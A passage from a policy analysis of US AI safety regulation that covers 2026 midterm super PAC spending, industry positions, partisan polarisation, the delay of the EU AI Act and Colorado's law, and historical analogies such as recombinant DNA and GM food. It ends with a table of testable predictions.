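None of these attempts has yet removed a state AI safety law. But Leicht thinks the repeated last-minute pushes used up goodwill and left Democrats sceptical of honest offers, which made a federal bargain harder to reach even for people who wanted one.

### Campaign money

Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one on AI, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, mostly from technology investors and OpenAI's president. It copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had built an enormous fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). A fund like that can close a window without spending much, because punishing one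 legislator may be enough to keep twenty others quiet.

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge, using campaign finance records, puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

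Bores came second in a field that CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) describes as crowded. The super PAC could claim a win, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Months earlier, Leicht had predicted that Bores would probably lose simply because he had so many rivals, and thought the attacks were giving Bores free publicity. So the result is poor evidence about whether the super PAC's money worked.

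The November results are clearer. They come mainly from Gage, with some details from Stan.

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman of OpenAI | Light regulation; one federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
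| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Democratic donors, teachers' unions, technology workers | Make the industry's money a political liability | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent in any other competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The winning candidates Public First backed included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will be in the House in January.

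Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of this wave are hard to separate from those of the money. Public First, for example, backed candidates of both parties but did well with only one party's. The groups that wanted stricter rules also spent more, by Gage's count $44.4 million to the industry side's $27.9 million, so it is odd to call the election a popular revolt against rich donors. Much of the money on both sides came from AI companies and their executives.

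Spending on candidates is only part of the money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a handful of wealthy people gave over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Some of this presumably pays for lobbying, and some is being held for 2028. Anthropic told Public First's nonprofit not to spend the company's gifts on elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million.

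The AI industry's political money now looks like a weaker threat, though. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's political committees less from now on.

### Losing to China, and the companies' second thoughts

Opponents of AI rules can argue that regulation would slow America down and hand the lead to China, without having to persuade people that AI is safe. This argument appeals to a different fear, and it suits politicians who would rather not defend the companies. It became much more prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed close to the best American ones at what appeared to be a much lower cost.

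The argument that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China is stronger against some rules than others. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, the United States might lose its lead under a regulator that could hold back each new model for several months, but not under a rule that developers publish a safety plan. People who invoke China seldom say which kind of rule they mean. China also regulates its own companies, and since August 2023 it has required many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment, though those rules mostly concern political content and are a poor guide to how fast Chinese developers can go.

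Polls suggest that the argument does not persuade most Americans, but it only has to persuade enough Republican senators to keep a bill below 60 votes.

OpenAI made the same turn. Altman had proposed licensing to senators in 2023, but when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, it said the federal government should make such rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, citing competition with China. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Anthropic moved the other way. It gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support in 2024, then in 2025 opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53.

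OpenAI's critics say it wanted regulation only while regulation was hypothetical. A kinder explanation is that the models of 2023 did less harm than people feared, so caution seemed less urgent. Both could be true, and the new administration's dislike of regulation must have mattered too. OpenAI's change of position hurt the prospects of a law, because a nervous legislator can support a rule more easily when the regulated companies say they accept it, and by 2025 OpenAI, the largest of them, no longer did. OpenAI was asking for legislation again by September 2026, so sponsors would be unwise to count on any company's support lasting as long as it takes to pass a bill.

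### The case against hurrying

Critics of AI regulation make a better argument when they say that laws written in a panic tend to be bad than when they cite competition with China. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change.

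Legislators who act early may guess wrong about what to regulate, and the mistake can last because statutes are hard to repeal. The thresholds in SB 1047, SB 53 and Biden's order count only the computation used in training, but developers have since got large gains by letting models compute for longer when they answer. The policy writer Dean Ball, who later helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, objected to SB 1047, arguing that the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the model itself. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would harm academic and open-source work because developers would fear being blamed for what strangers did with their models. Small firms also find it harder to pay for compliance than large ones do.

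Leicht, who is not opposed to regulation, worries that when a window opens, legislators who feel they must act will trade clauses until everyone has won something, and will put the quality of the bill second. He thinks the result could easily be a broad ban on state AI laws in exchange for a few rules about current harms.

Some evidence supports this worry. FOSTA passed almost unanimously, and nobody has shown that it reduced trafficking. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had almost nothing on general-purpose models, which became the main concern two years later. The 1962 drug amendments are evidence against it, since they still work tolerably well, but much of their text existed before the scandal.

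A law can pass quickly without having been written quickly, so the critics' argument for waiting until more is known counts most against bills that senators first draft after an incident. It counts less against a law that mainly collects information, such as SB 53, which also requires a state agency to review each year whether the law's definitions still make sense. The argument doesn't settle the matter for anyone who thinks AI could do irreversible harm within a few years, because waiting for better knowledge makes sense only if the knowledge arrives before the harm.

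### How AI became a party issue

Once an issue is identified with one party, the other has a reason to block legislation on it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff investigated why early US state AI laws mostly avoided this. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the debates over laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

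Of the legislators who answered, 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between parties, and 73 percent thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern. But the parties disagreed about how to regulate it. Formal government regulation appealed to 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred something looser. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to.

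The bills suggest what causes the division. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. An early version required proof that the software was free of bias. Some Republicans denied there was any racial bias to worry about, so the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked. The bill then passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped write it.

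In 2019 Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on party lines. Ten insurance associations had testified on one side and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups on the other, and no academics testified. The next year six academics testified for a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes.

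Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an AI bill keeps support from both parties when its sponsors describe a new problem, such as secrecy about how software works, and loses it when they tie AI to an old dispute, such as one over race. They call the choice of policy area "subsystem shopping". They also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats see notice and disclosure as a first step and Republicans see them as the last.

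The survey went by email to 7,355 legislators, but only 129 offices, about 2 percent, responded. Respondents resembled legislators overall in sex and length of service, with somewhat more Republicans, but people who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Only about 43 were Democrats. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of that size, but the findings of agreement are weaker, because a real difference of ten or fifteen points could easily go undetected. The study also covered only bills that passed, so it doesn't measure how often party conflict killed one. None of the bills concerned frontier AI, and both the survey and the bills predate ChatGPT.

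Later events fit part of the argument. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure, the sort of rule Jacobson and colleagues found least divisive, and both became law after stronger versions had run into trouble. But the July 2025 vote shows that Republicans would still defend state AI laws against their own leaders, and the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills have had sponsors from both parties. Congress seems to be only partly polarised on AI. Catastrophic risk may be a less polarising subject because neither party had an established position on it.

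### The months before the primaries

Early in 2026, Leicht forecast that Congress would do nothing before the midterms. He expected a short window to open when the new Congress sat in January 2027, because far fewer members would be satisfied with having done nothing. He expected it to close when the presidential primaries began, around late 2027.

In this account, the window closes because candidates want to campaign on AI, and a compromise would take the issue away from them. Vance would have to defend the administration's record, which would let Republican critics of the technology companies, such as Josh Hawley or Ron DeSantis, challenge him. Among Democrats, left-wing populists would attack moderates such as Newsom, who can't turn completely against AI without upsetting supporters in California.

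The first stage went roughly as Leicht predicted, though he didn't foresee the panic of September. He was wrong to assume that majorities would stay thin, and that changes the third stage. A few Democrats with presidential ambitions can't easily stop a bill in a House that their party controls by a wide margin, but they still could in the Senate, where Democrats will need four Republican votes.

He also expected the president to sign whatever Congress agreed on, since a veto would embarrass Vance. Trump has since called the danger a hoax, so this now looks like the weakest part of the forecast.

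Some people in both parties want AI legislation soon. Lori Trahan argues that voters backed guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, wants Republicans to write the president's AI accord into law and so win the issue back by 2028 (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). The two laws would differ enormously, but both writers think a law would help in the next election. Leicht assumes instead that candidates gain more from leaving the dispute unresolved. Hawley doesn't fit this assumption well, because he already has a testing bill and would surely rather campaign on a signed law than a stalled one.

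Democrats may cause the delay themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrat won in November and that they agree on little about AI. A member who wants to stop data centres and one who wants to license models may each prefer their own bill to a joint one. If Leicht is right about the primaries, Democrats have less than a year to resolve these differences. The Kids Online Safety Act took longer than that to reach a vote in the Senate.

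### Laws that shrink after they pass

Opponents can still undo a law after it passes. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after they passed. Congress removed many special exemptions from the tax code in 1986, then spent years adding new ones. In 1988 it expanded Medicare's cover for serious illness, but it repealed most of the change the next year after better-off pensioners protested at paying for it. But airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, so nobody could go back to it for protection, and airlines reorganised their routes and fleets around the new rules. Patashnik concludes that a reform survives when it breaks up the arrangements its opponents relied on and gives other people a reason to invest in its future.

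The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wanted rules for general-purpose models as well. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which hoped to develop leading AI companies of their own, pressed for self-regulation by code of conduct instead. Negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. Makers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The act came into force in August 2024, and the duties on these models took effect a year later.

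Meanwhile, the Union had started to worry about its economy. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported in September 2024 that Europe was falling behind and that its regulations were partly responsible. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed pausing the high-risk rules. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to delay these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

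The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which was true. The rules for the most powerful models survived. They had already taken effect, most of the leading developers had signed a code of practice explaining how they would comply, and a new AI Office in Brussels existed to enforce them. This difference is what we would expect from Patashnik's argument, although it also helped that these rules apply to only a few companies, most of them American.

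Colorado's law fared worse, because the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and was the first broad state law of its kind. Polis asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to June 2026. Trump criticised it by name in his December order. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, starting in 2027, that relies on notices and explanations instead of a duty of care.

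The postponed European rules and Colorado's act do not deal with catastrophic risk, so they are only a rough guide to what might happen to a law that does. Both were due to take effect about two years after they were signed, and opponents used that time to fight them. Before a law takes effect, companies have not yet paid for compliance, no one has benefited from the rules, and a delay looks harmless. By contrast, SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. If a federal law were signed in 2027 but its main duties did not start until 2029, a presidential election would fall in between.

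## How well do nuclear power, tobacco and the internet predict the path of AI regulation?

Nuclear regulation tightened within a few years of the first hostile press coverage, strong tobacco regulation took 45 years, and internet platforms still face no general federal law eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A forecast for AI depends on which features of these cases explain the difference in timing. The table compares the three cases in the United States.

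| | Nuclear power | Tobacco | Internet platforms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the image turned | Late 1960s in magazines, around 1980 in polls | 1964 | 2015 to 2019 | 2023 |
| Years to a first binding national law | 0 (licensing dates from 1954) | 1 (warning label) | Under 1 from the 2018 scandal (FOSTA, on sex trafficking) | No safety law after 3 |
| Years to a strong one | About 2 to 5 from the magazines' turn | 45 | None after 8 | None after 3 |
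| Venue that moved first | Licensing hearings and courts | Federal Trade Commission, then cities | California, on privacy | White House, then California |
| Who was harmed | Hardly anyone; neighbours were afraid | Smokers, later people near them | Users, especially children | Hacked organisations so far; potentially everyone |
| How widely people used it | Few thought of themselves as users | Nearly half of adults smoked in 1954 | Most adults | 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026 |
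| Existing agency | Yes, with power over every plant | For advertising only | For general consumer protection | A testing institute that can't block a release |

The dates when public image changed are the least certain. Magazine titles put the change for nuclear power about two years before regulation tightened, but polls put it nearly a decade after. How quickly a first law passes is also a poor guide to its strength, since Congress passed the cigarette label law in a year and the label then protected the companies for decades.

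Of the three cases, only nuclear power got strong rules quickly, and it differs from the other two in several ways. An agency already licensed every plant, critics didn't have to take a product away from millions of customers, and each plant had neighbours who could object to it. Three cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered most, because all of them set nuclear power apart from both tobacco and internet platforms.

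Like tobacco and internet platforms, AI has many users and no licensing agency. But its users may be less of an obstacle to regulation. Smokers would have noticed the McCain bill's price increase of $1.10 a packet, whereas few people would notice that the government had tested a chatbot before its release. A handful of companies train frontier models, so licensing them would be more like licensing reactors than policing websites. If this is right, the main obstacle is the lack of a licensing agency, which Congress could create.

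### What AI shares with none of them

AI changes much faster than reactors or cigarettes did. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because both could do irreversible harm and both have civilian and military uses. It finds that the main difference is how fast they spread. Fission needs rare materials, while a model can be copied easily once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that make it work. Rapid change makes safety evidence go out of date, as well as laws. Doctors could study the same kind of cigarette for thirty years, but a good safety record for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

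Many AI developers also warn about their own product, whereas tobacco executives denied the danger under oath and Facebook kept its research on teenagers private. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, and several called for a slowdown in 2026. These warnings make it harder for critics to accuse AI companies of concealment, an accusation that badly damaged the cigarette companies, although a company could still hide a particular danger while warning about the general one.

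Nuclear power partly resembles AI in its military interest, because it grew out of the weapons programme. But a utility's reactor was not a weapon, so critics could oppose it without seeming to disarm the country. The same AI model can repair a bank's software and find flaws in an enemy's network. That gives a president reason to want control over the strongest models, and perhaps also to prefer private arrangements with companies over a statute that binds both them and the government.

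### The cases that people forget

Nuclear power, tobacco and internet platforms make convenient comparisons because the public turned against all three and long, well-documented fights followed. Choosing cases this way creates selection bias. Suppose twenty technologies each cause a scare, twelve of the scares fade within two years, and historians write about the other eight. Someone who read only the histories would expect every scare to last, although most faded.

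Nobody has a full list of technologies that briefly frightened people, so we don't know what proportion were later regulated. The 98 lobbying issues that Baumgartner and his colleagues followed are probably the closest thing to an unselected sample, and policy stayed the same on about 60 percent of them. Looking closely at a case where experts raised the alarm and Congress took up the issue, but no statute followed, can partly make up for the missing data.

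### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Mertz and Berg gave up the experiment. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

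In July 1974 Paul Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed to resume the work under strict precautions.

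The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They required stronger containment for riskier experiments, up to laboratories with airlocks and compulsory showers. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The recombinant DNA guidelines did not bind private companies. *Recombinant DNA research* (Krimsky and Ozonoff, 1979) reports that four municipalities and two states passed laws to fill the gap. The states were Maryland and New York, and the municipalities included Cambridge, Massachusetts. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, written by critics of the research, describes molecular biology reaching local front pages for the first time. The policy subsystem was losing control of the subject in the way Baumgartner and Jones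 describe.

In Congress, Senator Ted Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 bills introduced between the guidelines and the end of 1978, all by Democrats. Some would have set up a study commission, and others would have required licences for the research, with fines of up to $50,000 and possible prison terms for offenders. Supporters of a federal law disagreed about whether it should preempt stricter local rules.

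Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, recalls the reaction in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. In February 1977, officials invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including the penalties. Two weeks later, a bitter public forum at the National Academy of Sciences, where protesters chanted "we will not be cloned", ended the scientists' remaining indifference. In June, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account of the push for regulation. Legislators gradually lost interest over the next year, and none of the 14 bills became law.

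### Why there was no statute

The most popular explanation is that the scientists regulated themselves. *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory safety, claims that "by being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation". The National Library of Medicine adds that researchers were used to guidance from NIH committees, and that the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored that guidance.

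The timing doesn't fit this well, because the bills came after Asilomar and the guidelines. Fredrickson thought that the scientists' decision to proceed cautiously had provoked a "dangerous overreaction". Some researchers also broke the guidelines. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes researchers in San Francisco who cloned a rat insulin gene in early 1977 using material that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the clones after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. An observer in a laboratory there wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

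Falling estimates of the risk explain the timing better. The molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had hardly consulted specialists in infection, who thought it very unlikely that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become able to cause an epidemic. Specialists reviewed the evidence at a workshop in June 1977. Some of the people who had raised the alarm now told Congress that a law was unnecessary. The *Letter from Maxine Singer to U.S. Representative Richard Ottinger* shows that one of them was Singer, a biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar. Many of the experts came to agree, unlike those at Love Canal, who had contradicted each other in public, so a legislator who wanted a bill had fewer respected scientists to quote.

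Susan Wright, a historian of science, rejects this explanation. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, she argues that social interests settled the dispute, including those of governments, corporations, genetic engineering firms and the scientists themselves, and that nobody had resolved the technical problems. There is good evidence that money was involved. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar. One of the technique's two inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and the other, Stanley Cohen, worked hard against legislation.

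Spivak and colleagues tentatively suggest that visible benefits, such as human insulin made by bacteria, outweighed the ethical worries. But Genentech announced its insulin in September 1978, after Congress's interest in legislation had waned. They also suggest that legislators may not have understood the science, which is plausible but hard to test.

American institutions can't be the whole explanation. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how West Germany's attempt at a genetic engineering law also failed, in 1980, after research organisations resisted it. Wright's account and the technical one are also compatible. Commercial and professional interests explain why scientists lobbied so hard, and lower risk estimates help explain why legislators believed them. If a modified bacterium had made a laboratory worker seriously ill in 1977, lobbying alone would probably not have stopped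 legislation.

The government also had an alternative to a new law. When looser guidelines took effect in January 1979, Health Secretary Joseph Califano had agencies such as the FDA use their existing powers to extend the rules to private companies. No agency has comparable powers over AI, and AI companies' voluntary commitment of September 2026 is not backed by funding like the NIH's.

These explanations imply different things for AI. If self-regulation mattered most, the companies' commitment might hold off a statute. If lower risk estimates mattered most, Congress will stay interested unless the people who raised the alarm change their minds, and in late 2026 several were becoming more worried. If commercial interests mattered most, the implication is less clear, because AI companies have far more money at stake than Genentech did, but some of them are asking for a law.

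By Fredrickson's account, the NIH guidelines needed revision within six months of appearing, but the revision took two more years because the original text included no procedure for changing it. An AI statute with fixed definitions and thresholds would have the same problem, and Congress is slower than the NIH to revise its rules.

### Genetically modified food

Genetic engineering later came to have two public images. American officials mostly regulated modified crops under existing laws. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* traces American oversight of biotechnology back to the NIH guidelines, which other federal agencies adopted and the NIH later relaxed. In 1992 the FDA decided that food from modified plants generally needed no special approval if it was much like ordinary food. American farmers began planting modified soya and maize in the mid-1990s,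 and within twenty years these varieties covered about nine-tenths of the country's soya and maize land.

In 1990 the European Community passed laws specifically for genetically modified organisms, which required approval for each crop. American modified soya arrived in 1996. Earlier that year, after years of official reassurance, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Campaigners attacked "Frankenstein food", and supermarkets took it off their shelves. The European Union approved no new modified crops from late 1998 to 2004, and in 2003 it adopted strict rules on labelling and tracing.

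Americans, like Europeans, viewed genetically modified food unfavourably. In a 2015 Pew report, 57 percent of Americans said it was generally unsafe to eat, against 11 percent of the scientists surveyed. Americans bought it anyway, often unknowingly. Europeans differed mainly in that they cared enough to complain to supermarkets and governments, and European law required approvals that opponents could block. American critics of nuclear power had used reactor licences in the same way.

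Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food on 1 July 2016. Later that month, Congress overrode the state law with a national standard that let companies disclose the information through a QR code. Cigarette companies got a similar deal from Congress in 1965.

People in most European countries worry less about AI than Americans do, so Europeans aren't simply more cautious about technology. The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so opponents have less to block than they did under the rules on genetically modified crops.

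### Arguing from analogy

Scholars have long disagreed about how useful such comparisons are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software with many uses, that private companies develop it, that it changes quickly, and that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

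Hatz replies that much of the work drawing on nuclear history doesn't depend on a close similarity between nuclear technology and AI. That history supplies concepts such as deterrence. It also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also shows that governments have seriously discussed proposals that would normally sound extreme, which may make people more willing to consider bold ones for AI.

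That is a good defence of those uses, but it doesn't extend to forecasting. A warning can be useful even when two cases differ, whereas predicting when Congress will act requires similar causes. Most of the works in the review also concern weapons, treaties and international bodies. Those on domestic rules cover what an AI regulator could copy from nuclear safety, such as making developers show that a risk stays below a set limit. That is a separate question from how the public and Congress come to want such a regulator. Hatz also reports a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, two scholars in the review, that nuclear history is a single case.

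Some researchers argue that AI companies, like cigarette makers, influence regulators by shaping the research officials rely on. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to federal agencies about AI. Businesses offered less evidence than the others did in comments of the same length. This is some evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, at least in public comments. The study didn't test whether AI companies fund friendly research and keep unfavourable results private, which would be a closer parallel with tobacco.

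### Predictions that could fail

The theories of Kingdon and of Baumgartner and Jones don't include dates. The deadlines below are arbitrary, but without deadlines no outcome could count against the predictions.

| Prediction | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The next federal AI safety law will mostly reuse proposals that were public before the event that gets it passed | Drug law of 1962, Superfund, GDPR | Its main provisions first appear after the event |
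| Federal rules will change in one large jump | Baumgartner and Jones | By the end of 2030 Congress has built a strong system through small yearly steps |
| Companies will accept a strong federal law mainly in return for preemption | Cigarette labels, privacy, labels on modified food | The main AI companies support a strong law that leaves the states free |
| Companies will win on details while few voters follow the issue | Culpepper | Congress imposes licensing over their objections while about 1% of Americans name AI as the top problem |
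| Public demand for stricter rules will fall after a law passes | Wlezien's thermostat | Demand holds or rises over the next two years, although most people know about the law |
| Bills will lapse if leading experts come to agree that the danger is small, even if the public stays worried | Recombinant DNA | Congress passes a strict law after such a change |

California has already cast some doubt on the prediction about jumps, because legislators there passed SB 53 in 2025 and added outside assessment a year later. The prediction about preemption will probably be tested first. The three bills before Congress in December 2026 leave stronger state laws in place, so the companies must decide whether to support the bills on those terms.

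Kingdon's central claim is harder to refute because, whether a bill passes or fails, one can always say afterwards that the problem, the proposal and the politics came together or that one of them was missing. A forecaster would have to say in advance what counts as enough of each, for example a bill with sponsors from both parties and a president who has promised to sign it.
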